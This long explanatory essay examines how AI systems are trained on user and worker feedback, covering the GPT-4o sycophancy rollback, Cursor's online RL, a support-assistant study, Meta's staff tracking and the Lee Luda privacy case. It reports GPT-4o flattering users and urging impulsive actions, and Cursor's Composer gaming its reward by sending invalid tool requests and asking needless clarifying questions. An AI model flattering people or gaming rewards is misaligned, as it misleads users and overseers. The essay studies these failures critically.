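OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o episode resembles the second version of the example. The April update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, as well as an additional reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The company called this an early assessment and did not publish the weights. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, said more simply that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback".

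Before the launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared prompts. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests required for a launch specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with other users'. Those who got the new version seemed to like it, but this kind of test measures thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use. Training had already rewarded the model for pleasing users, so testing whether it pleased them was unlikely to reveal sycophancy.

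Expert testers inside the company also tried the model, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, these tests did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), the New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. Three, however, said that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a company chat channel to discuss sycophancy in the new version, known internally as HH. These accounts could both be true if that discussion never entered the formal test results. But if it reached the people who decided on the launch, they overrode a specific warning as well as the testers' vague unease.

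OpenAI writes that "we decided to launch the model" because of the positive signals from users, but it names no person or committee. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT that year, was overseeing the update, but they don't say who gave final approval. They also report that people who tried HH were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily, a measure that had become important to the product team.

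The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was praising them excessively. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI also acknowledged that the model had more serious effects, such as validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had decided the behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

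That earlier version, GG, dated from late March and was also too flattering, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted in a post about "the last couple of" updates. But GG was better than its predecessors at mathematics, science and coding, and OpenAI wanted to keep those improvements. The tendency to flatter was in the weights, so staff could not delete it separately. They could only replace the whole model or train it further.

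Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. The GPT-4o update HH was in full use for only a few days, and the cases do not show how much training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to any of the crises.

OpenAI then committed to explicitly approving a model's behaviour before each launch, and to blocking a launch over issues such as deception or personality even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. This is a form of ratification, but it applies to a whole model, not to individual lessons. The company also planned to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates. It said it would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily, but it did not promise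 to stop training on their reactions, and it still decides how to measure satisfaction.

### Sycophancy testing since the rollback

The *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports that OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the scores in training GPT-5, its next major model, to reward less sycophantic replies. On prepared prompts, GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040, with lower scores meaning less sycophancy. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common with the fast model than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI ran both measurements itself. The figures from live use are the better evidence, because a model trained against a sycophancy score should do well on a similar prepared test.

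Users' reactions still shaped GPT-5 through its router, the software that chooses which GPT-5 model answers a question. The router learns partly from which replies users prefer and when they switch models.

In October 2025 OpenAI added evaluations for emotional reliance and mental health, and its later reports emphasize them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) and *GPT-5.6* (August 2026) have no separate sycophancy score in their safety sections. Both use simulated users who hold long, difficult conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. A model that encouraged a delusion should do badly on these tests, but one that praised a hopeless business plan might not. OpenAI may still test for ordinary flattery internally, but the published scores no longer let outsiders compare models on it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT の GPT‑5.6 Sol を改善し、無料ユーザーの利用機会を拡大* (2026), which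 announced the August models, says GPT-5.6 Sol offers useful corrections where mere agreement would not help, but the system card has no score for checking this.

OpenAI also had to weigh conflicting evidence before the August release. In the simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies were acceptable, down from 96.7% for the model it replaced. The decline was statistically significant, although OpenAI had made the test deliberately hard and does not treat it as an estimate of ordinary use. OpenAI had seen no increase in undesirable replies in online experiments, and it released the model and promised to investigate the discrepancy. In April 2025 it had also given reassuring live results more weight than a warning. This time, however, it checked live use for harmful replies rather than for replies that users liked, which is considerably better evidence of safety.

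OpenAI can now also test a model in realistic conversations before release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes doing this by replaying past conversations with the new model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, for GPT-5.4, the method correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time when the frequency of a kind of behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release. The method could reveal flattery that would count as success in an A/B test, provided someone has decided to look for it.

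Silberling (2026) reports in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* that GPT-4o stayed available in ChatGPT until February 13, 2026, and was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy. OpenAI had intended to retire it in August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, but some users complained that the new model was colder and that they had lost a friend.

### Cursor's Tab model

Accepting code differs from praising a reply because the programmer then has to use the code. Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next action and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) explains how the company trains the model on whether programmers accept its suggestions. At the time, the model was handling more than 400 million requests a day.

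In their simplified version, the model gets a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. With rewards of 0.90 and −0.10, the threshold would be 10%, and programmers would see many more wrong suggestions. The model learns from programmers' reactions how likely they are to accept a suggestion, but Cursor decides how much interruption a useful suggestion is worth. The actual reward also accounts for a suggestion's size and for jumps to other places in the code.

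The method needs reactions to the current version of the model, so Cursor releases a version, collects reactions, trains on them and releases the next. In 2025 each round took an hour and a half to two hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of requests was unchanged, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Most of the improvement came from withholding suggestions that people would have ignored. That is still useful, because unwanted suggestions break a programmer's concentration.

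### Retraining a coding agent every five hours

In March 2026 Cursor described a similar process for Composer, its coding agent, which can edit files and run commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that each cycle draws on billions of tokens, the pieces of text that models process. Software converts users' responses into rewards, which are used in training to adjust the model's weights. Cursor then tests the new version and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours.

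In an A/B test with Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3%. Cursor did not publish margins of error for these figures. The gains are modest, but they can add up because the company can repeat the process several times a day.

Composer also learned to exploit gaps in the reward. Cursor at first discarded any training example in which Composer sent an invalid request to a software tool. A discarded example could not lower Composer's score, so the model learned to send invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

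In the second case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. Composer could avoid a penalty for bad code by asking a clarifying question instead of writing code. Clarifying questions are often sensible, so a user might have mistaken this for caution. Cursor noticed through its monitoring that Composer was making fewer edits, and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such cheating harder to get away with. In a simulated test, a cheating model gets a higher score, but real users want their work done and will object, so each attempt becomes something like a bug report. They say this holds only if the reward "truly captures what users want". GPT-4o's testers liked the flattery, so their reactions did not reveal the problem. Cursor found the problem with clarifying questions by monitoring the share of edits.

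Users' reactions are probably more informative for code than for conversation, because a faulty program often fails in front of the person who accepted it. But Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, which is too soon to expose a hidden security hole like the one in Mozilla.ai's memory-leak example. Cursor also trains its models on artificial tasks, some of which automated tests can score. It used 25 times as many of these tasks for Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, as for Composer 2. The model learned to game some of the rewards from these tasks too.

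### Whether users knew they were voting

Both companies disclose that they train on users' data. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that clicking thumbs up or thumbs down may send the entire conversation to training, even if the user has opted out. On OpenAI's forum, o.auth asked in *Thumbs up/down appear = Conversation used for training?* what the buttons meant for someone who had switched training off. Another user could only guess from the rules for a different OpenAI product. One exchange doesn't show how many people are confused, but the confusion is understandable for someone who has opted out.

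Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* allows the company to train on prompts, code and "editor actions" when a setting called Privacy Mode is off. New users choose this setting when they sign up. Martisiute (2026) reports accidentally allowing training while writing the *Cursor AI Privacy Settings Guide*.

A system can also treat a user's inaction as feedback. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's method that counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, even if the programmer only stopped to answer the phone. This rule is RLinf's, and Cursor may not use it.

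People who read these policies learn that a company may train on their data, but not that a click might change how a chatbot speaks to everyone else. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. Someone who clicks thumbs-up to thank it for a recipe has not knowingly expressed a view on how it should respond to a stranger's delusion.

The feedback also comes from only some of the people affected. OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' conversations by default, and Cursor excludes anyone with Privacy Mode on. People who never click thumbs-up or thumbs-down have no influence through that signal, and frequent users have more than occasional ones unless the company corrects for it. Neither company describes correcting for differences in taste between groups, as Community Notes does. People outside the conversation can't give feedback either, even if they bear the consequences when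 ChatGPT encourages someone to act on impulse.

Letting the affected people influence what a system learns may not protect them. Suppose the retailer trained its complaints agent on shoppers' ratings. Shoppers who did not know they were entitled to a full refund might be delighted with half and rate the agent highly, and the agent would learn the same lesson from those ratings as from the lawyer note.

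Users have no formal way to contest what a model has learned. A thumbs-down adds one more rating, and opting out removes the user's future conversations from training, but neither reverses what the model has already learned. ChatGPT users can give it standing instructions or choose a different personality, but this changes only their own conversations. Public complaint worked quickly in April 2025 because GPT-4o's flattery was obvious and often funny. A slight increase in insecure code would be much less likely to cause an outcry.

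### Needs that no committee would find

Users' reactions can nonetheless reveal things that nobody would think to ask about. Reactions across 400 million requests a day give a good indication of when programmers welcome a suggestion, which no committee could write down in full. Jackson and colleagues, describing Composer's training, say that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Similarly, one of OpenAI's main lessons from the GPT-4o episode was how many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a priority.

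This is a strong reason to collect reactions, but a weaker reason to let them change the weights without review. A thumbs-up does not show whether the user valued the facts in a reply or the compliment that came with them. It also records how the user felt at the time, possibly long before they acted on the advice. OpenAI's testers could recognise that something was wrong with HH because they were judging its behaviour, not just whether they enjoyed it.

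A provider could use reactions to find possible lessons and have people decide which to reward. Before adding a new signal, staff could train a trial version and read the replies whose scores had risen most. For GPT-4o in April 2025, such a sample would probably have contained a lot of praise. People at Cursor could not read everything in a five-hour cycle, but the company could require a named person to approve each change to the reward and review a sample of edits weeks later, when hidden faults have had time to appear.

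The reviewers would still work for a company that wants people to keep using its product. In October 2025, six months after the rollback, Turley told OpenAI's staff that the new, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

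## A customer-support assistant trained on the best workers' conversations

Employees also produce training data for AI systems, often just by doing their jobs. The best-studied case is an assistant that suggests replies to customer-support workers. Its maker trained it on past support conversations and gave extra weight to those of the top performers. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond measured its effects at a Fortune 500 company in *Generative AI at Work* (2024; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025).

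The company, unnamed in the study, sells business software to small American firms. Its support workers, most of them in the Philippines, answer technical questions by text chat. A session lasts about 40 minutes, most of it spent working out what is wrong.

### How the best workers' habits reached the others

The AI firm that built the assistant started with GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and trained it further on the company's support chats. Each chat had labels for its outcome, such as whether the worker had solved the problem and how long it took. Chats by top performers counted for more in this training. A further round of training favoured replies that showed empathy, pointed to the right documentation and avoided unprofessional language.

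The study's main text does not give the size of the extra weight, but an invented figure shows what it can do. Suppose the best fifth of workers write a fifth of the chats, and each of their chats counts three times. Their share of the total weight is then

(3 × 0.2) / (3 × 0.2 + 0.8) = 43%

The software monitored each chat and showed the worker suggested replies and links to internal documents. It had learned, for example, that "Happy to help you get this fixed asap" tended to go with good outcomes. Workers could send, edit or ignore the suggestions, and on average they followed 38% of them.

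The best support workers tend to ask more questions before they propose a solution, which keeps them from solving the wrong problem. Few of them could write down a rule for when to ask and when to stop. A model can learn such habits from examples without anyone approving each one.

Two companies decided which workers' practices became the standard. The software company already judged its workers by speed, problems solved and customer satisfaction, and the AI firm chose to favour those who did best on these measures. The study does not describe workers taking part in either decision.

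At the retailer, a ranking by speed could favour the people who talk shoppers with lawyers into accepting half.

### Results among 5,172 workers

The company introduced the assistant mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. Workers first had to attend a three-hour online session with one of only two trainers, and the budget limited the number of places, so members of the same team got access at different times. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used these differences to estimate the effect, with the equation

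y_it = δ_t + α_i + β·AI_it + γ·X_it + ε_it

Here y_it is the performance of worker i in month t. δ_t covers whatever affected everyone that month, such as tax season. α_i is the worker's usual performance, X_it is their experience in the job, and ε_it is what remains unexplained. AI_it is 1 once the worker has the assistant and 0 before, so β is the estimated effect of having it.

| Measure | Average before access | Estimated change |
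|---|---|---|
| Problems solved per hour | 1.97 | +0.30 (15%) |
| Length of a chat | 43 minutes | −3.7 minutes |
| Chats handled per hour | 2.4 | +0.37 |
| Share of problems solved | 82% | +1.3 points, not statistically significant |
| Customer satisfaction score | 80 | No meaningful change |

The least skilled fifth of workers solved 36% more problems per hour. New workers also learned the job faster, and after two months with the assistant they did as well as people with more than six months' experience and no assistant. The most skilled fifth solved about as many problems per hour as before. They handled slightly more chats, but the share of problems they solved and their customers' satisfaction both fell slightly.

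Managers chose who got access first, which could inflate the estimates if they picked their strongest workers. To check, the researchers replaced each worker's own start date with the date when the assistant first reached that worker's team. The estimated gain rose from 0.30 to 0.55 problems solved per hour, so the managers' choices probably don't explain the result. A small randomised pilot gave similar figures, but the researchers compared its users with everyone else who lacked the assistant because they had no record of who was in the control group.

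The study covers one company and a model that is now very old. More recent evidence also suggests that the best workers have the least to gain. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, reports signs that AI can disrupt the way top performers work.

### Outages and converging language

Some workers seem to have learned from the assistant rather than only copying its suggestions. When it broke down for minutes or hours, workers who had used it still finished chats 15% to 25% faster than before they first got it. This advantage was small if the outage came a month after they started using the assistant and larger after three months, as one would expect if they were learning. It appeared only among workers who had followed the suggestions closely from the start.

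Outages were rare, so these estimates are rough, and the chats during outages may have been unusual. The researchers also had data only on how long those chats took, not on whether the problem was solved.

The researchers then compared what workers wrote, using a score that runs from 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for texts with the same meaning. Without the assistant, the score between the least and most skilled workers' chats stayed at 0.55. With it, the score rose to 0.61. For comparison, highly skilled workers' own chats from before and after they got the assistant scored 0.67. The less skilled workers changed their writing more, so they were probably writing more like their more skilled colleagues. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, because the topics customers raise also affect the wording.

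### Who has a claim to the know-how

The employer can argue that the chats are its work product because workers wrote them in paid hours, on its systems, for its customers. Employers have long used good employees' methods to train others, and managers here already reviewed chats with workers each week. Workers also learned some of their skill from the company's product training and their managers' tips.

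Other workers benefited too. Customers wrote more politely to people who had the assistant and asked for a manager almost 25% less often. Fewer new workers quit, although the researchers are less sure of this result because the company may have given access to people it expected to stay.

The top performers have a different complaint. A training manual contains what employees can explain and have usually been asked to explain, but the assistant also learned things that these workers could not have put into words and may not have known they were giving away. The study does not report whether anyone asked for their consent. Workers do not agree to train a system that could reduce the need for them just by knowing that managers review their chats.

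Skilled workers may also lose bargaining power. A company that depends on a skilled worker's methods has to keep the worker, but once a model has learned those methods, the company can still use them after the worker leaves. *The Economics of Generative AI* (Brynjolfsson and Li, 2024), a summary of their research, repeats Brynjolfsson's warning that a focus on human-like AI can weaken workers' bargaining power, which he calls the "Turing Trap". The study roughly estimates that the company could handle the same number of problems with 12% fewer hours of work, but better support might also bring in more questions, and the study has no data on what happened to hiring.

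The pay scheme in the study did not compensate workers for supplying training examples. They got an hourly wage plus bonuses for meeting targets. Managers estimated that bonuses made up 20% to 40% of take-home pay. They thought the assistant might have raised bonuses, but warned that companies commonly raise targets when too many people meet them. Top performers whose habits helped colleagues meet their targets could then face higher targets themselves.

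Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that paying people to contribute to training could become important, both for fairness and for the company's own interests. The best workers followed more of the model's suggestions over time, even though the quality of their chats slipped. If they stop working out their own answers, later versions of the model will have less to learn from. During the study, however, people who received later versions gained about as much as the first users. One manager said that some contact centres already have skilled workers review the suggestions and write better ones, which at least makes the contribution a recognised part of the job.

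The employer has a good case for using the chats, but a weak one for using them without telling anyone, and a weaker one for raising the targets of the workers who supplied them. A worker acting alone can do little about the secrecy or the higher targets, because the assistant learned from millions of conversations and would hardly change if one person withheld theirs. The top performers could change it a great deal if they withheld theirs as a group, which gives them a reason to bargain together.

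### Meta's recording of its own staff

In April 2026 Meta told its American employees that it would record how they used their work computers. According to Fortune's *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI* (2026), tracking software captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots in a list of work apps and websites. Meta wanted its models to learn ordinary skills such as using dropdown menus, and it told staff in a memo that they could help just by doing their daily work.

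Almost anyone can use a dropdown menu, so Meta could have paid contractors to demonstrate it, and they would at least have known what the job was when they took it. *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* recounts, from leaked audio, how chief executive Mark Zuckerberg explained his preference for employees at a staff meeting. He said that models learn from "watching really smart people do things" and that Meta's staff were on average much more intelligent than such contractors. By that reasoning, the recordings were valuable because of who the employees were.

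At first, employees could not opt out. They worried that the software would capture passwords, credit card details and immigration documents, and some feared that they were training their replacements. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes another memo that gave grounds for this fear, describing a future in which agents "primarily do the work" and employees direct and review them. That spring Meta also cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). The recordings can hardly have made those jobs unnecessary, because Meta had only just begun to collect them, but the timing added to employees' worries.

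More than 1,800 employees eventually signed a petition to end the programme. The Next Web (2026) reported in May that colleagues in Britain had begun a union drive. In June Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. They could also ask for a full exemption, but the memo announcing this didn't explain who would qualify, according to The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked, for 30 minutes*.

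The petition had not stopped the programme, but Meta suspended it after one of its engineers found that people across the company could open the collected data, including private conversations. *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak* reports that a Meta spokesperson said there was no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data. The programme was still suspended in September, but not cancelled, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta indicated that taking part would be optional if the programme returned. Meta has not disclosed whether it trained any model on the recordings.

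Optional participation would be a real improvement, but the employer has only promised it, not agreed it with the staff. Employees who have just seen a tenth of their colleagues go may also hesitate to refuse.

Reporters at the American newspaper group McClatchy had a related dispute, over the reuse of their work rather than training. In *What We're Reading*, Phillips quotes an account of how they found a colleague's article republished in choppier prose and without his name, after McClatchy had put it through an AI rewriting tool. The reporters could recognise the story, but a support worker has little chance of recognising their own habits in a suggestion on someone else's screen.

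### What works councils and unions can demand

German employees have a stronger legal position. In any workplace with five or more employees, they can elect a works council, an in-house body separate from the trade unions. On some matters the council has a right of co-determination, which means the employer cannot go ahead until the council agrees. *Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (Brenscheidt, 2026), a guide for employers, describes this right as a veto.

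Section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act generally gives the works council a right of co-determination over IT systems that collect data about identifiable employees. The council and the employer usually settle the details in a written works agreement, which can take months, according to the law firm GÖRG. But GÖRG's *No mandatory co-determination in relation to data protection* (2025) reports a ruling by a regional labour court in Hesse that the right does not extend to data protection as such.

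The right of co-determination depends on what the employer can see. In a Hamburg case described by the law firm Freshfields, employees used ChatGPT and the employer received no information about who used it or when. The court found that the right did not apply, even if the provider kept such records. Freshfields expects a different result where the employer can access the data.

Under that distinction, a support assistant like the one in the study would probably need the council's consent. To give the best workers' chats extra weight, someone has to link each chat to its writer's scores, which the employer holds. The council's claim would be weaker if the employer removed the names and sent every chat to the AI firm with equal weight. The law protects employees from being monitored but does not give them ownership of their know-how. A council could still use its veto to bargain for notice,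 a contributor's bonus or a freeze on targets.

Recent union gains in North America mostly concern jobs and surveillance. In October 2026, seven workers at a Washington bookshop approved a contract that allows AI to enhance their work but not to replace or displace human labour, according to the Labor Heritage Foundation's *Book Workers Ratify New Contract With Artificial Intelligence Protection Clause*. The Communications Workers of America welcomed new California laws that require large businesses to offer customers a human agent during business hours and require a person to review an AI system's decision to discipline or dismiss a worker. None of the laws the union lists covers training AI on employees' work.

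The most relevant contract is at TELUS, a Canadian telecommunications company, because the 3,000 union members it covers include call-centre and technical-support workers. *3,000 United Steelworkers members reach new contract with TELUS* (St. Pierre, 2026) lists wage increases totalling 12.25%, stronger job protections when the company redeploys work, and new limits on GPS tracking. The list includes nothing about training AI on the workers' calls or chats. The contract runs until December 31, 2031, so if its full text has no such clause either, the members may have to wait five years to negotiate one.

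## Lee Luda: private messages reused in a chatbot, and what regulators ordered

Support workers at least know that their employer can read their chats, but the South Korean start-up Scatter Lab built a chatbot from messages that people had sent each other in private.

Scatter Lab ran an app called Science of Love, which estimated whether someone had romantic feelings for the user. The user exported a conversation from KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messaging app, and uploaded it. For about $4.50, the app analysed things like how quickly the other person replied and who usually wrote first.

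On December 23, 2020, Scatter Lab launched Lee Luda (called Iruda in some English reports), a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. More than 750,000 people used it on Facebook Messenger within a month, according to *South Korea*, an account by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum. Users soon complained that it made hostile remarks about gay and disabled people. It also gave out names and home addresses. Buaeri's *AI 'Iruda' Service Temporarily Suspended* reported that Scatter Lab apologised and suspended the service on January 11, 2021.

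### Real sentences as replies

Scatter Lab used about 9.4 billion of the messages, from some 600,000 users, to train a model on what people tend to write after a given message. It also built a database of replies from about 100 million sentences that women in their twenties had written in the messages. When someone wrote to Lee Luda, the software picked one of these sentences and sent it (Jo, *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*).

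Lee Luda replied to users with sentences that real women had typed to people they knew. If a user had told it about a bad day, it might have replied with one woman's message, such as "Come over, I'll cook." If that message had included her address, the chatbot could have sent that too.

Scatter Lab therefore kept the messages in both a memory store (the reply database) and the model's weights. It chose whose sentences to store by the writer's age and sex, but nobody could have approved the sentences one by one, because reading 100 million of them at one a second would take more than three years without a break.

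### Why "new service development" was not consent

On April 28, 2021, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission announced that it had found eight violations of the Personal Information Protection Act. It imposed 103.3 million won in fines and penalties, about $92,900 at the time, or roughly 172 won (15 US cents) for each of the 600,000 users. The commission also issued corrective orders.

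Scatter Lab had not removed or encrypted names, phone numbers and addresses before training. It had processed information about people's sex lives without separate consent, collected children's data without asking a guardian, and kept the data of people who had closed their accounts. It had also published 1,431 of the messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, where they stayed online until January 2021. These messages included 22 first names and 34 locations.

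The dispute over consent centered on the phrase "new service development," which the privacy policies of Science of Love and an older Scatter Lab app, Text At, listed among the purposes for collecting data. *Case Study of the AI Chatting Service's Violation of the PIPA* (Park, 2021) explains that Scatter Lab treated logging in as agreement to the policy.

The commission rejected this because users could not have foreseen the result. Someone who uploads a chat for relationship advice expects the company to analyse it, and might expect the company to use it to improve the analysis, but would not expect a chatbot to repeat their sentences to strangers. The commission added that such reuse took away people's control over their information and exposed them to harm they could not predict. Scatter Lab had therefore used the messages beyond the purpose for which it collected them.

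According to Jeon, Go and Namgung (2022), this was the first South Korean case about whether using data to train an AI system goes beyond the purpose for which the data was collected. The decision was close, and the commission's chair, Yoon Jong-in, said that "even the experts did not agree".

Park, a lawyer who advises companies, says vague clauses are common because a company that later thinks of a new use for old conversations can hardly ask everyone for consent again, so it writes a broad purpose into the terms from the start. Under the commission's reasoning, the broader the purpose, the less likely the consent is to count. Companies could instead remove whatever identifies people, but Park considers it practically impossible to find every personal detail in billions of free-text messages. A detail like "the café under my sister's flat" is much harder to recognise than an address.

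### The people on the other side of the chat

Only one participant in a KakaoTalk conversation had to upload it to Science of Love, and the others may never have heard of the app. Asia Economy named the lack of consent from users' partners as a key issue when the service closed, but the violations that FPF and Jo describe mainly concern the apps' own users.

The partner never saw any terms, so better terms would not have solved this. Scatter Lab could have kept only the uploader's messages, but a chatbot needs both sides of a conversation to learn which reply fits which message. A company could instead ask the partner directly before using a conversation, but many partners would refuse, particularly when the uploader wants to find out in secret whether they are in love.

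People now do much the same with general chatbots. A user who pastes a partner's messages into ChatGPT and asks what they mean has given the provider another person's words. The user can turn off training on the conversation, but the partner can't, and probably doesn't know the conversation took place.

### The civil judgment

Fines go to the state, so some users also sued. About 300 people joined at the start, Kang reported in January 2021 in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins*. The Seoul Eastern District Court ruled for the plaintiffs on June 12, 2025.

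Scatter Lab argued that it had pseudonymised the data, meaning it had replaced identifying details so that nobody could recognise a person without further information. It also argued that training the chatbot was scientific research, for which South Korean law allows the use of pseudonymised data without consent. The court rejected both arguments, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*.

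The court awarded between 100,000 and 400,000 won per person, or about $73 to $290. Scatter Lab appealed the following month, according to *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* (Lee, 2025), and Hogan Lovells lists the case as under appeal.

Even the lowest award is almost 600 times the fine per user. If all 600,000 users had received it, Scatter Lab would have owed 60 billion won. Paying 300 people the highest award would total 120 million won, close to the original fine. A company's financial risk under such a ruling therefore depends mostly on how many people sue.

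### Orders to destroy a model

On January 15, 2021, before the commission ruled, Scatter Lab said it would destroy the reply database and the trained model once the investigations ended. It would delete the original conversations only for people who asked, according to Koo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*. Destroying the model removed what it had learned, but the company could keep much of the original data and train another model on it. It brought Lee Luda back in October 2022 with a model that writes its own replies. By then it had also pseudonymised the training data, according to Asia Economy's *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training*.

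In the same month as Scatter Lab's promise, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about face recognition and had kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts. The settlement, which became final in May 2021, required Everalbum to delete those photos and any face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos or videos.

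The FTC has used the same remedy since. In 2022 it made WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, destroy any algorithms derived from data its Kurbo app collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 it required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete images from its face-recognition system, along with the models built from them. South Korea's commission ordered the payment company Alipay to destroy a model that scored users, according to ChosunBiz's *Kakao Pay and Apple fined 8.3 billion won for sharing user data* (2025).

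Having to destroy a model can deter a company more than a fine. A company might see a fine of 15 cents a person as a reasonable price for training data, but it gains nothing from breaking the rules if it has to destroy the model. This remedy suits a model built mainly from data the company should not have used. It is much less suitable for a general chatbot, because the unlawful material may be a tiny part of the training data and millions of people may depend on the chatbot. Courts can also stop a company from deleting data, as when a US judge made OpenAI keep chats that its users had deleted.

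### Erasure and objection in Europe

The EU's GDPR gives people rights they can use without waiting for a regulator to open a case. They can ask a company to erase their data, for example when they withdraw consent or the company no longer needs the data, though this right has exceptions. If the company relies on "legitimate interests" instead of consent, they can object, and the company must stop using the data unless it has compelling grounds to continue.

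These rights are fairly simple to apply to a transcript. Whether they apply to a trained model depends on whether its weights contain personal data. Scatter Lab claimed in 2021 that its model's weights could not contain any, because the model stored only vectors, which are lists of numbers. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, published a month earlier by Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, had already weakened that argument. It showed that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, could be made to reproduce hundreds of passages from its training data word for word, including some with names, phone numbers and email addresses. Lee Luda's first model only chose among stored sentences, so its leaks could come straight from the database, but a model that writes its own text can leak training data from its weights.

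In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, said that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous and that regulators must judge each model separately. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data from it, or obtain such data through ordinary questions, using any means they could reasonably be expected to use. The opinion sets no numerical threshold, so a company can't know in advance which test result will be good enough.

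The Board also considered what regulators can do when a company has trained a model unlawfully. They can fine the company, restrict the use of the model, or order the company to erase the unlawful part of the training data. If that is not possible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model, provided this is proportionate. If the company has made the model truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to the model's operation, even if the training broke the law. A person could then have a valid complaint about the training but no right to have the model changed.

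### Why a lesson is hard to remove from the weights

Each training example slightly changes many of the model's weights, and later examples change them again. No particular weights correspond to one person's messages, so there is no separate part of the model to delete.

The surest method is to train the model again without the data. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed a cheaper version. They split the data into separate parts, called shards, train a small model on each and combine the answers. When someone asks for deletion, the company retrains only the model that saw that person's data. If there are S shards and k people ask, and each person's data is in one randomly chosen shard, the expected share of shards to retrain is

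1 − (1 − 1/S)^k

With 100 shards, one deletion request means retraining 1% of the system. If the roughly 300 people who first joined the lawsuit against Scatter Lab had all asked at once, about 95% of it would have needed retraining. A person whose friends all uploaded their conversations would appear in several shards, so that person's request would require more retraining. Splitting the data also tends to make the combined model less accurate, which is a serious drawback for a large language model.

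Other methods adjust the finished model so that it stops giving certain answers, but this can hide a fact without removing it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, took models that had supposedly unlearned a set of facts and retrained them on some of those facts. The models' accuracy on the other facts then returned to 88% of its original level. If the information had been removed, learning one fact should not have brought back an unrelated one.

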